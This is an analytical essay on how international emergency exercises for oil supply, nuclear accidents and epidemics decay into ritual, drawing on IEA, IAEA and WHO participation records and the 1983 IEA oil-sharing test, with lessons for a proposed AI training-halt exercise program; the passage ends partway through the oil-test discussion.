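# How international emergency exercises turn into routine, and how an AI halt exercise program could avoid it

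## Standby emergency systems, their exercises, and what decay means

In an international emergency exercise, governments, international organizations and sometimes companies rehearse their response to an imagined disaster. Such exercises matter most for standby regimes, which are international arrangements that governments activate only in an emergency. An official who would release oil stocks in a supply crisis, or send radiation experts to a damaged reactor abroad, may do so once in a career or never. Unlike city firefighters, who get regular practice on real fires, these officials get most of their experience from exercises.

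Exercises can also turn into routine. Delegates come and someone writes a report, but nobody knows any better whether the system would work. Three existing regimes, which deal with oil shortages, nuclear accidents and epidemics, face the practical questions of how this happens, how often, and which rules might prevent it. The same questions apply to an AI halt, in which several companies or countries would stop specified frontier AI training together. A halt would need a similar standby arrangement, which does not exist yet, and an exercise program for it is so far only a proposal.

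### Three standby regimes

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments founded in 1974 after the 1973 oil crisis, runs the emergency system for oil. Members that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. When a severe disruption occurs or threatens, the IEA's Secretariat estimates the lost supply, the commercial stocks and the spare production capacity, consults industry experts, and may recommend a collective action. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* allows a couple of days for this. Member governments then release stocks or restrain demand, each in proportion to its share of the members' oil consumption. They have agreed on six such actions: in 1991 before the Gulf War, in 2005 after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, in 2011 during the Libyan civil war, twice in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in March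 2026, the largest so far, over the conflict in the Middle East. Since 2002 the Secretariat has also run Emergency Response Exercises (EREs), which replaced an older series of oil-sharing tests. An ERE usually has two parts: an exercise run entirely by email, which tests whether governments can communicate and collect emergency data, and a session in Paris, which trains delegates in how the oil market works and how members carry out a response plan.

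Two conventions adopted in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, cover nuclear accidents, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states carry them out. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to warn others when an accident at its facilities has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The Assistance Convention lets a state ask others for help, directly or through the agency. The IAEA's *EPR exercises and training* describes three levels of Convention Exercise, or ConvEx. ConvEx-1 tests whether national contact points, which must be reachable day and night, answer and how fast. ConvEx-2 rehearses specific parts of the system, such as requesting assistance or forecasting a release. ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise for a severe emergency and lasts several days.

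The International Health Regulations, last fully revised in 2005, cover epidemics and bind the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO). A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern. WHO's Director-General, advised by an expert committee, decides whether to declare such an emergency and what to recommend. Countries themselves must trace the cases, staff the hospitals and share the data. Health exercises range from checks of contact points to national discussions of a pandemic plan. McDarby, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *The global pool of simulation exercise materials in health emergency preparedness*, noted that health agencies use exercises widely, often because the Regulations or national law require them, but found little information on exercises that test whether health systems function.

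### Kinds of exercise, and the cycle around them

Planners sort exercises by how much of the response people carry out. In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and say what they would do. The pressure is low, and a facilitator can compress a week into an afternoon. In a functional exercise, or command post exercise, staff coordinate and give orders from their emergency centers as they would in a crisis, but nobody has to go out into the field. In a full-scale exercise, the centers are staffed and people or equipment also deploy, normally in real time and across several agencies. Smaller drills practice a single operation. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) report in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* that exercises with real operations take more time and money than discussions, but have revealed errors that had gone unnoticed in discussions and everyday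 work. Hospitals in England have to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and both a major live exercise and a command post exercise every three years.

The exercise day is one part of a longer cycle. Beforehand, designers set the aims and the scenario and write the injects, which are pieces of scenario information that players receive at planned moments. Organizations choose whom to send. On the day, evaluators watch the players, and they then write an after-action report, normally with recommendations. Somebody has to carry out those recommendations before the next exercise can test whether the fixes work.

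*Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) lists five aims for exercises: planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation. Organizers often combine several in one event to justify its cost, which causes trouble because the aims call for different designs. For example, a trainer wants players to get through the procedure and remember it, while an evaluator wants to find the point at which they fail. Jackson and McKay conclude that completing an exercise shows something about preparedness, but that it is often unclear what, or how much.

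### What decay means

As part of their remedy, Jackson and McKay define response reliability as the probability that a response system will deliver a given level of capability at a future incident. They imagine a district whose plans allow it to feed 1,000 evacuees for a week. Poor coordination between agencies might cut that to 900, and several breakdowns at once might cut it to 600. Engineers call each possible breakdown a failure mode. An exercise tests the system only to the extent that its failure modes can appear during play. If the scenario assumes that the agencies cooperate, the exercise will show a capacity of 1,000 even if the true figure is lower.

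Decay is the loss over time of an exercise program's ability to find and repair weaknesses. In some cases, organizers postpone exercises and eventually stop holding them. Ritualization is a form of decay that is harder to notice, because the exercises still take place on schedule but can no longer reveal a failure. Both terms describe the exercise program rather than the response system, which may still work well even when the exercises no longer test it. An exercise can go smoothly because the system is strong or because the exercise cannot detect weaknesses, and a good result doesn't show which is true. Telling them apart requires examining how the exercise works, and five questions cover most of what to examine.

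1. Do those who would act take part? A ministry that sends one junior official to observe, while its crisis center stays closed, appears on the list of participants without having tested anything. This is token participation.
2. Does the scenario include the hard decisions? In an oil crisis somebody goes short. In an epidemic a government may have to report an outbreak that will cost it trade and tourism.
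3. Can anything surprise the players? They may know the date, the story and the expected answers weeks ahead, and the story may run on unchanged whatever they decide.
4. Does someone independent judge the result? Organizers who grade their own exercise have reasons to be kind.
5. Does anyone repair the weaknesses that turn up, and test them again? An office can record a recommendation as carried out (closure) long before a later test shows that the weakness has gone.

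A single "no" is a defect, but it does not necessarily mean the program has become a ritual. Decay is a change over time, so answers from one year are not enough to show it. A program whose scenarios never contained a hard decision was weak from the start, and may need a different fix from one that decayed.

An exercise can be easy without having decayed. On 22 March 2017, 108 health managers and commanders in Manchester took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop that introduced a new plan for distributing mass casualties among hospitals. It was deliberately simple and involved moving no patients, which was sensible because the participants were new to the plan. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff used the same plan to work through 187 simulated casualties in real time. If the region had instead dropped Socrates, repeated Elsa every spring with the same casualties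 and agenda, and reported each time that it had tested the plan, the program would have decayed even though the tabletop was no easier than before.

Low cost is not a sign of decay either. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, reviewed simple simulations of the type used in Socrates and concluded that they give staff many of the learning benefits of a full-scale exercise, including time pressure and the discovery of gaps, for much less money and disruption. Some of the same researchers studied Manchester, so this evidence is not wholly independent.

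### Why a hollow exercise can survive

One would expect people to give up an exercise that teaches them nothing. Two sociological theories offer reasons why they might not.

In *Mission Improbable*, Lee Clarke examined how companies and agencies prepare for catastrophes. He used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that have no chance of success but serve as symbols of control, for the organization as much as for the public. His cases include the plans for cleaning up oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. The law required a plan for a huge spill, but nobody had ever cleaned one up, so the planners pieced together guesses from smaller accidents, where the cleanup had mostly failed. According to Clarke, the knowledge needed for a sound plan may be unattainable.

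Applied to exercises as well as plans, the theory predicts that hollow exercises will be most common for disasters without precedent, that scenarios will stay within the size the plan can handle, and that organizers will present the results to outsiders as reassurance. It would count against the theory if an agency announced a failed exercise and withdrew its plan, or if a plan worked in a real emergency. The IEA's six collective actions are evidence that its plan worked, at least for releasing stocks, although the IEA itself is the source of the claim that each action visibly helped the market.

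*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) treats an organization's formal structure as "Myth and Ceremony." Modern societies hold firm beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, a safety officer, or an emergency exercise. An organization that adopts these things gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not they help it do its work. Meyer and Rowan argue that the organization prevents conflict between its formal structure and its daily work by decoupling them, or keeping them separate, and that confidence and good faith take the place of inspection.

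This theory predicts that exercises persist because an outsider expects them, such as a regulator, an accrediting body or a treaty partner. It also predicts that the people who run the exercises will be separate from those who hold the budget and the powers, that attendance can stay high while nothing changes, and that nobody will look closely at the results. An organization would be evidence against the theory if it invited inspectors in, published their scores and changed its staffing or stocks in response, or if it kept up demanding exercises that no outsider required. Many countries hold nearly identical exercises, but this proves little by itself, since they could have copied an exercise because it was good. *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a later review of this research, points out that many empirical researchers had reversed the theory's causal order by treating similarity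 between organizations as the cause of a practice's spread, when it may be the outcome.

The theories differ on ordinary emergencies. Clarke's mechanism needs an event that nobody knows how to handle, while decoupling could make even an exercise for a motorway pile-up an empty formality. This makes a Dutch study of hospitals useful, *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents*, in which Verheul, Dückers and colleagues (2018) asked whether such exercises contribute to preparedness or are ritualism. They collected 32 evaluation reports on exercises for hospital crisis teams, from two points in time. Of the reports, 81 percent described objectives, but only 30 percent of the items for improvement had any link to those objectives. The number of items rose in six categories between the earlier and later reports, stayed level in two and fell in six. The researchers could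 not establish that the team members learned from taking part.

The detached objectives are roughly what decoupling would produce, and they appear in a field where workable plans exist. But a hospital short of time and trained evaluators would write the same reports without trying to keep up appearances, so the study shows weak evaluation but does not establish the motive. The item counts are also hard to interpret, because a shorter list can come from a better team or a more lenient evaluator.

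### What research finds about the benefits

Educators often grade evidence on training by the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: whether participants liked it, whether they learned something, whether they behave differently afterwards, and whether the organization's results improve. Many studies of exercises measure the first two levels, but few measure the last two.

Participants tend to rate exercises well. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that in Costa Rica and Mongolia, more than 85 percent of those who answered a questionnaire after a tabletop on a respiratory pandemic rated it positively for coordination between sectors. Similar shares in Mongolia and the Cook Islands thought their side was better prepared. These are opinions collected at the end of the exercise. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (Dausey and Moore, 2014), which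 drew on exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, found that participants gave their lowest ratings to the exercises' ability to identify key gaps. Countries that had exercised together nevertheless reported that this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic.

The broadest source on learning from exercises is Skryabina and colleagues' scoping review (2017), which searched four medical databases and analyzed 86 studies of exercises for health professionals, 65 of them from the United States. Immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about plans and procedures and felt more competent and confident. Organizations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies followed the effects into daily work or a real emergency, and the review could not determine whether the gains last or improve a response.

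Later work has not filled this gap. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence on how to build better exercises. It screened 353 database records and the same 86 studies, and kept fifteen. Ten of these described one exercise each, and many of the lessons came from questionnaires or from the reflections of the people who had built the exercise. Only six of the fifteen gave enough information to satisfy more than half the items on a standard quality checklist. Evidence for evaluation methods is no stronger. *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (Beerens and Tehler, 2016) found that researchers seldom study evaluations for their own sake, and called it urgent that anyone who recommends a method present the evidence for it clearly.

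Part of the difficulty is that real disasters are rare and have no control group. The response to the Manchester Arena bombing came close to having one. On 22 May 2017, two months after Elsa and a week less than that after Socrates, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Arena, and 116 more needed hospital treatment. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to that year's attacks in Britain. Of the 86 who answered, 79 had worked on the Arena bombing. Thirty-six of the 86 had been in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Skryabina and colleagues compared the two groups on eighteen measures, including their own performance, clarity of roles, command, communication and equipment. The groups differed only on personal training, which those who had exercised rated higher, at 3.61 on average against 3.06. That difference held after correction for the number of comparisons.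 On their own performance the averages were 4.06 and 3.94, which is no reliable difference.

The researchers nonetheless claim "strong objective evidence" that the exercises enhanced the response, but a survey in which volunteers rated themselves is not objective. The interviews with 21 responders are more persuasive because they describe particular decisions. The casualty distribution plan was still under development in May, and one interviewee said that managers would not have used it that night without the confidence Socrates had given them. A clinician had learned to keep operating theater space free for head injuries and did so. Staff who had missed the exercises relied on colleagues who had attended, which would shrink any difference between the groups in the survey. Of those who took part in Socrates, 86 percent said that it made a difference to their response, compared with 38 percent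 for the Elsa tabletop.

Routine exercises are still useful. Staff change, and new duty officers have to learn the forms, the telephone numbers and the order of events. The IEA describes the ERE chiefly as training, so a session that familiarizes new delegates with the system has met its aim even if it uncovers no problems. Repetition may also keep skills from fading. One Manchester responder panicked for a couple of minutes, found an action card and then worked as trained, but could not say whether it would have gone so well if the exercise had been six months earlier. If skills fade that quickly, a dull exercise every year may keep people better prepared than an excellent one every ten years.

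The other benefit of routine exercises is working contacts. Another responder said that many staff in a huge hospital never meet, and that Socrates had taught them what the others do. Officials in different countries meet even less often, so they may gain more from a regular gathering. But only those who attend benefit, and the contacts help in an emergency only if the attendees are also the people who will have to pick up the phone.

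## Who takes part, how often, and how fully

The simplest version of the claim that exercise programs decay is that countries stop taking part. Testing it requires three measures. Frequency is how often organizers hold the exercise, compared with how often they promised to. Headcount is the number of countries that take part. Depth is how much of its real response each country activates, from a duty officer who acknowledges a message to a ministry that opens its crisis center and sends a team abroad. A program can decline on one measure but not the others. Most published figures are headcounts, which are easy to collect but are a poor guide to readiness.

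The record does not support a general decline in how often exercises are held or how many countries take part. The IEA now holds its main oil exercise less often. Attendance at the IAEA's largest nuclear exercise may have slipped since 2017, but more countries took part in 2025 than in 2005. A WHO health exercise in the Western Pacific has run every year but one since 2008, and it drew the most countries in 2024. Organizers publish much less about how fully countries take part, and seldom in the same form twice, so in most series outsiders cannot tell whether this has changed.

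### Oil: a two-year exercise with a six-year gap

The IEA says it holds the ERE every two years, and it apparently did so until 2018. McAleavey (2014), in *IEA prepares for oil supply disruption scenarios*, reported that the seventh ERE ended on 18 November 2014 and that the previous one took place in 2012. The ninth took place on 28 and 29 June 2018 (IEA, 2018). This numbering fits a series that began in 2002 and ran every two years.

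The IEA then fell behind its two-year schedule. It reported in the OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices* that it had postponed the 2020 exercise because of the Covid pandemic. It held the tenth exercise on 19 November 2024, more than six years after the ninth, and still announced it as a "biennial" event. Had the IEA kept to the schedule, the 2024 exercise would have been the twelfth. The pandemic was a good reason not to bring delegates to Paris in 2020, but a weaker reason to drop the half of the exercise that runs entirely by email.

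The IEA has also run or joined exercises that carry no ERE number. It held joint exercises with Thailand in 2009, India in 2012 and China in 2015. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *IEA holds first Emergency Response Exercise in China* reported that more than 70 people met in the port of Ningbo for the 2015 exercise. For the years around the long gap, the IEA lists only a regional exercise that four Central European countries organized in 2018, one in Chile in 2019 under the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, and Thailand's annual domestic exercise. These are useful to the countries concerned, but none brings all the IEA's members together to practice a joint decision.

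Attendance followed a different pattern. No decision of the IEA's Governing Board requires members to attend, and they pay for their own travel, but the IEA says in the compendium that all of them generally take part. In November 2014, 29 members and ten other countries attended. An exercise in February 2018 drew 44 countries, which the IEA (2018) called the broadest participation ever: all 29 members, seven countries that were joining the agency or associated with it, including China and India, and eight European Union states outside it. The 44 countries accounted for about 70 percent of world oil demand, compared with 46 percent for the members alone.

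The record is less impressive than it first appears. The eight European Union states took part in 2018 through the European Commission, which leaves 36 countries that participated directly. Attendance grew from 39 countries in 2014 to 44 in 2018 including the states that the Commission represented, but fell to 36 without them. The IEA also contrasted 2018 with earlier exercises at which partner countries had only observed. But McAleavey reported that in 2014 the IEA's director said members and partners were working together in an ERE for the fourth time.

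It is also unclear which exercise set the record. The February event was probably the email half of the ninth ERE, which followed in June. The IEA did not label it that way, but it tested what the email half of an ERE tests: communication under time pressure and the reporting of emergency data. If so, the record was set in the part of the exercise that officials can do from their desks. For June, the IEA named only five countries besides its members: Thailand, Morocco, Croatia, Latvia and Slovenia. For November 2024, it reported over 100 delegates and named eight partner countries but did not say how many members were present, so the series cannot include that year.

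The ERE has little depth, mostly by design. Its predecessor, the Allocation Systems Test (AST), took many weeks each time and a great deal of work from governments and oil companies. It tested a scheme for physically sharing oil, and the IEA reorganized its testing when members came to rely on releasing stocks to the market instead. The ERE's main session takes two days. The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meeting* (2014), a notice that allowed American oil companies to attend, gives the agenda for 2014. Delegates began with an overview of emergency policies, a session on "oil market basics" and a review of an earlier scenario. They then worked through three new scenarios, each first in small groups and then in a full meeting.

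The IEA says that the delegates range from newly hired staff to senior experts, and that the more experienced ones lead the small groups. This mix suits a training course, but it does not show whether the person who would have to authorize a release at home has ever practiced doing so. The public announcements do not give the delegates' ranks, and the committee that reviews each exercise meets in confidence.

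### Whether real oil releases replaced the missed exercises

The members did get practice from real emergencies during these years. In March and April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they agreed unanimously on two releases totalling 182.7 million barrels, and the IEA (2023) announced the end of both in June 2023. On 11 March 2026 all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice as much. ENA's *All 32 IEA Member Countries Agree to Release Oil Reserve* (2026) reports that a conflict that had begun eleven days earlier had cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous volume.

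A real oil release is a fuller test than any exercise, because governments have to commit oil that they may need later and the data have to be good enough to act on. A release can therefore replace a missed exercise as a test, at least of the response that the crisis calls for. The 2022 releases could replace the exercise due that year, but not the one due in 2020. When Russia invaded Ukraine, more than three and a half years had passed since the ninth ERE, and the members still reached agreement. This is evidence against the idea that the gap had already damaged the system.

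A real release is a poorer substitute for the training an exercise provides. It trains only the officials in post at the time, and the IEA gives staff turnover as a main reason for repeating the exercise. Partner countries gain less from it, because the duty to contribute falls on members. Officials also practice only the measures the crisis requires. The 2022 actions consisted of stock releases, so they gave members little joint practice in restraining demand, the other main tool. Officials who make a mistake in a real shortage also cannot stop and try again.

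The first release of 2022 came almost four years after an ERE, and the 2026 release came 16 months after one. If members delivered their shares faster or more completely in 2026, that would suggest the exercise helps, but only weakly, because the two emergencies differed so much in size.

The exercises have clearly become less frequent, but one long gap is weak evidence that members have lost interest, because the two missed dates coincided with a pandemic and a real oil crisis. On a two-year schedule, the eleventh ERE is due in November 2026. Another long delay without a comparable excuse would be much stronger evidence of decay.

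### Nuclear accidents: who attends and who activates

The IAEA holds ConvEx-3 every three to five years and builds it around a national exercise in a host state. It has held six since 2005. The longest interval, from July 2008 to November 2013, exceeded the five-year maximum by four months. The IAEA postponed the exercise planned for 2012 because of the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, according to its *ConvEx-3 (2013) International Emergency Response Exercise* (2014). Since then it has held the exercise every four years, so the frequency has not declined.

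The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2005) International Emergency Response Exercise* (2005) and the report for 2013 list the countries that attended by name. Attendance figures for 2008 come from a news report, Scoop's *Nuclear accident drill in Mexico hailed a 'success' by UN agency*, and those for 2017 come from an announcement made before the event, PreventionWeb's *IAEA and Hungary to conduct international exercise to test global response*. Figures for the two latest exercises come from the agency's own news releases, IAEA (2021) and *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

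| Year | Host | Countries | Change from 2005 | International organizations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Romania | 62 | – | 8 | IAEA |
| 2008 | Mexico | 74 | +19% | 10 | Scoop |
| 2013 | Morocco | 58 | −6% | 9 | IAEA |
| 2017 | Hungary | 82 (announced) | +32% | 11 | PreventionWeb |
| 2021 | United Arab Emirates | 77 | +24% | 12 | IAEA |
| 2025 | Romania | more than 75 | at least +21% | 10 | IAEA |

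The apparent decline from 82 to 77 to "more than 75" is too small to rely on, because the first figure is a forecast and the last is a minimum. Also, of the two detailed lists, only the 2005 one includes the host and the IAEA itself. With both included, 2013 had 59 countries and ten organizations.

A fairer measure would be the share of parties to the Early Notification Convention that take part. Attendance was at least a fifth higher in 2025 than in 2005, but the convention has also gained parties since 2005. If the number of parties grew faster than attendance, the share fell. Calculating the share would require the number of parties in each year, and the result would still be approximate because the IAEA invites all its member states, whether or not they have joined the convention.

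The reports contain more detail on how fully countries took part. In 2013 each country could choose between two levels. At Level A, its contact points received and confirmed messages, and its staff practiced using the IAEA's emergency website. At Level B, it also tested parts of its own emergency response. Of the 58 participating countries listed, 34 chose Level A and 24 chose Level B. Germany, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which all had nuclear power plants at the time, chose Level A. The 2013 report has separate evaluations for 14 of the 24 Level B countries.

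Countries had a similar choice in 2005, between "minimal" and "active" participation, but the list for that year does not record which each country chose. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the share of active countries has risen or fallen.

Participation narrowed in the same way in a smaller exercise a decade later. On 3 October 2023 the IAEA ran a ConvEx-2c, which tests arrangements for responding to a nuclear or radiological emergency that crosses borders, alongside a national exercise in Romania. The IAEA's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness* reports that 62 countries and international organizations took part, 30 countries activated their emergency response centers, and eight countries sent field teams to Romania, where they measured radiation from the air and from cars and helped with decontamination. The 30 countries that activated centers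 made up 48 percent of all participants. Their share of the participating countries was higher, because some participants were organizations.

The others' participation may still have been useful. A distant country with no team to offer may have had no reason to open its crisis center, but it was worth checking that a message would reach it. The figure becomes misleading when an organizer reports 62 participants and a minister assumes that 62 responses were tested.

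Judging by field teams, countries are taking part in ConvEx-3 more fully, though the number of participants has stayed flat. The 2021 exercise was the first to include an international assistance mission, with experts from France, South Korea and the United States. In 2025 seven countries sent teams. Geography and the Covid pandemic may explain part of the increase, because the 2021 exercise took place in the Persian Gulf during the pandemic, while two of the seven countries in 2025, Bulgaria and Moldova, border Romania, the host. The length of the exercise shows no clear trend. It lasted 48 hours in 2008, 25 in 2013 and 36 each time since.

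Hosting is the largest commitment a state can make to these exercises, and there are signs that states are reluctant to do it. A host has to simulate a release of radioactive material with effects across its borders, keep the exercise going for at least 24 hours, and assign someone to work with the IAEA on it for a year. Romania's national exercise in 2023 took 11 months to organize and involved more than 1,000 responders and workers. The IAEA received two offers to host the 2005 exercise, from Slovenia and Romania. For the exercise planned for 2012, it sent invitations in July 2010 and wrote to Korea and China to encourage them, but a year later it had only one offer, from Morocco, which has no nuclear power plant. It then asked the states with nuclear power programs to reconsider, and none offered to host. The Fukushima accident happened during that search and may partly explain the lack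 of offers. But Romania hosted again in 2025, even though the rules give priority to regions that have not yet hosted.

The IAEA organizes about five convention exercises a year, so most of them are at the two lower levels. The share of contact points that answer a ConvEx-1 check would be the best early warning of decay, because the checks are simple and the result is hard to make look better than it is. Tracking decay this way requires response rates for every year. Headcounts from single events, such as a well-attended ConvEx-2c, don't show the trend at the lower levels.

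### Epidemics: a long series and a new one

WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific has run International Health Regulations (IHR) Exercise Crystal 17 times since 2008, according to WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025). The exercise tests the National Focal Points, the offices that governments must keep reachable at all times to exchange alerts with WHO. The only year missed was 2009. WHO's *What would you do if faced with "cat flu"?* explains that the regional office put its resources into the H1N1 influenza pandemic instead. This is a clearer case of real use replacing an exercise than the oil releases, because the focal points spent that year exchanging messages with WHO about the pandemic, which is what Crystal rehearses.

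Crystal also went ahead in 2020 and 2021, when Covid was keeping health ministries busy and the IEA had put off its own exercise. Crystal's core tasks need only email, a telephone and a conference link, so participants can do them even during a travel ban.

Attendance has varied but has not declined overall. In 2008, 23 of the 27 countries invited took part. WHO opened the exercise to all 37 countries and areas in the region in 2016, and 28 joined. Attendance since then was lowest in 2019, when 14 took part and at least five countries stayed away because they were fighting measles outbreaks. It rose to 35 in 2024 and was 31 in December 2025, when the region had 38 countries and areas.

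WHO has recorded the same tasks in Crystal for many years, so its data also show how fully participants took part. In most years WHO reached every participant by email. The share that joined a conference call or video meeting rose from 38 percent in 2015 to 100 percent in 2024. The share that notified WHO of the invented outbreak rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 96 percent in 2022, but was only 57 percent in 2024. Scenarios and monitoring methods changed over the period, so one bad year may mean little.

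The telephone results are more worrying. WHO got through to 26 of 30 participants in 2017, but only 21 of 35 in 2024, when attendance was the highest in the exercise's history. The share reached has stayed between 50 and 63 percent since 2021. It was 29 percent in 2016, so the long record is erratic rather than a steady decline. But an organizer who looked only at attendance would have seen improvement since 2017, while the number of countries WHO could reach by phone fell.

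Another of Crystal's measures can overstate how fully governments take part. WHO records whether a focal point contacts other parts of its government, such as the agriculture ministry or the disaster agency, and 66 percent did so in 2024. Emailing a WHO staff member who plays the ministry counts as contact. The focal point then practices deciding whom to ask, but nobody learns whether the real ministry would answer. The measure can also understate participation, since WHO cannot see a conversation between two officials in the same capital.

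Many of Crystal's players are the focal points, who are the right people for a test of notification because they would send the real message. More senior officials would have to decide on travel restrictions or the release of medical stocks, and WHO now has a separate series for the wider response, Exercise Polaris. It tests the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework for connecting countries' emergency staff and sending experts where they are needed. *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025), a notice in the Saudi Medical Journal, reports that more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies, networks and other partners took part in the first edition in April 2025. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that 26 countries and areas and more than 600 health emergency experts took part in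 Polaris II a year later.

Polaris II was larger, and countries reportedly took part fully. *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies*, from the public health network EMPHNET, says that every participating country activated its emergency coordination structure. About half of the participants in the 2023 nuclear exercise did something comparable. But countries that volunteer for a demanding new exercise are likely to be keen, and the 26 that took part are a small fraction of the 196 states bound by the Regulations. It is also hard to establish how senior the participants were. WHO calls the exercise high-level and refers to "health emergency leaders," which could mean a minister or the head of a duty office.

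Two editions are too few to show whether the series is decaying, and although attendance rose, some of the participating countries changed. Canada, Colombia and Costa Rica took part in the first Polaris. PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026), from WHO's regional office for the Americas, names five countries that took part in the second: Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Paraguay and Suriname. Only Colombia appears in both groups. A series that keeps recruiting new countries can report record attendance every year even if few return to find out whether they have improved.

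## How designers leave out the hard parts of a scenario

Even when every country attends, an exercise tests little if its scenario leaves out what the participants would find hard. In international exercises, participating governments often help write the scenario that will test them, because they supply the staff and can stay away from an exercise they dislike.

The IEA's Allocation Systems Tests, held seven times between 1976 and 1992, show in unusual detail how this happens. Members of Congress asked the U.S. General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine American participation in the fourth and fifth tests. GAO staff attended planning meetings, watched parts of the tests and read internal papers, including drafts that officials never finished. They did not examine other governments in the same way, so some of those governments may also have avoided difficulties without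 leaving a public record.

### Who gets oil in a shortage

The IEA originally planned to share out oil among its members, instead of releasing stocks to the market as it does now. Sharing would start when a disruption cut members' supply by 7 percent or more. A formula then gave each country a supply right, the amount of oil it was entitled to, based mainly on its past consumption and the demand cut required of every member. A country with more oil than its supply right had to provide the difference to others (its allocation obligation), while a country with less could expect to receive oil (its allocation right).

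GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983) shows how this worked for the United States. The country normally used about 16 million barrels a day. Its share of the imagined shortage was 2.4 million, leaving it a supply right of about 13.6 million. It had lost only 1.1 million barrels a day of imports in the crisis, so it owed the remaining 1.3 million to other members.

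Oil could reach the countries that needed it in three ways. Companies could reroute their own cargoes, as they would in any crisis. They could also make voluntary offers to supply or receive oil, which the IEA would match with the help of industry experts. If a country's obligation was still unmet, the IEA could tell its government to issue a mandatory supply order, which required companies to ship the oil. Planners expected rerouting and voluntary offers to move nearly all the oil.

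Companies hesitated to volunteer oil if their domestic competitors could keep theirs. Most IEA countries therefore had or were setting up fair-sharing programs, which spread the burden over all the oil companies in the country. The United States had abolished its controls on oil prices and allocation in 1981 and was the only member without such a program, according to GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985). Of 15 American oil companies GAO surveyed, 12 wanted the government to ensure fair sharing, or at least be ready to.

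In a real shortage, buyers and sellers would have had to agree on a price, companies would have had to give up oil when it was especially valuable, and a government might have had to force them to.

### The 1983 test: a huge shortage without a price

In the first three tests, participants moved imaginary barrels around the world without agreeing on prices, and many observers called this unrealistic. After the third test, in the autumn of 1980, all the members agreed to consider including price in the next one, AST-4. They wanted to know how long bargaining would delay deliveries and how many offers would fail because the two sides could not agree.

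The United States chaired a design group of government, company and IEA officials that began work in December 1981. GAO's *Determination of Oil Price in the International Emergency Sharing System* (1982) describes the debate over price in the IEA's committees. A technical subgroup, also chaired by the United States, considered methods ranging from a free market to full regulation and proposed a market-based one with some limits. In June 1982 most governments and oil companies supported including price in the test, but the United States, West Germany and several American companies opposed it. The IEA's Secretariat then suggested a weaker version, in which experts would study reported prices separately from the main test and nobody would negotiate. The United States opposed this too, and the design group rejected it. In October the IEA's committee on emergencies recommended going ahead without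 prices and having independent experts follow the test instead.

The opponents argued that companies might not bargain as they would in a crisis if no money changed hands, and that an invented price could become a false standard for a real emergency. Supporters replied that the same doubt applied to everything else in the test. If a company's cargo offers were realistic enough, they saw no reason to distrust its prices. They also warned that a problem too difficult to rehearse might cripple oil sharing in a real crisis.

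The members also disagreed about how the real system should price shared oil. The IEA's founding agreement based the price on comparable commercial transactions, which people generally took to mean the market price. The IEA's emergency manual called for term prices, which are fixed in longer contracts, rather than spot prices, which can change daily. American companies expected spot prices to be high in a shortage. American officials wanted market prices, while some other governments preferred term prices because spot prices would make their oil much more expensive. Officials could have read any price rule in the scenario as a victory for one side.

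The United States reasonably wanted members to settle the principle before they tested it. Members agreed on a flexible pricing standard in December 1983, after AST-4 had ended, but they still had no binding procedure for settling a price dispute quickly.

AST-4 ran for eight weeks in May and June 1983, after 17 months of preparation, and involved all 21 countries then in the IEA. In the scenario, a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz cut supplies from the Persian Gulf by half, and sabotage cut Nigeria's by three quarters. Members lost 16 percent of their oil, or 4.9 million barrels a day, far more than in any real disruption until then. Twelve countries had to supply oil to the other nine. Participants ran the whole sharing process in the first five weeks and a shorter version, without voluntary offers, in the last three.

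The designers had nevertheless removed much of the political difficulty in advance by assuming that the members agreed with one another and that the IEA had already activated the system. No one redirected any oil, and no government made its citizens use less. Participants had more barrels to allocate because the shortage was enormous, but they did not have to argue about whether to share at all. The size of an imaginary disaster is therefore a poor measure of an exercise's difficulty.

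### How the American obligation fell by half

Governments could also make the test easier during play by what they assumed about their own response. The U.S. Energy Department decided to rely on the market. It calculated that the price of oil would rise from $38 to $98 a barrel within two months, and that Americans would then use exactly 2.4 million barrels a day less. It also assumed no substantial hoarding.

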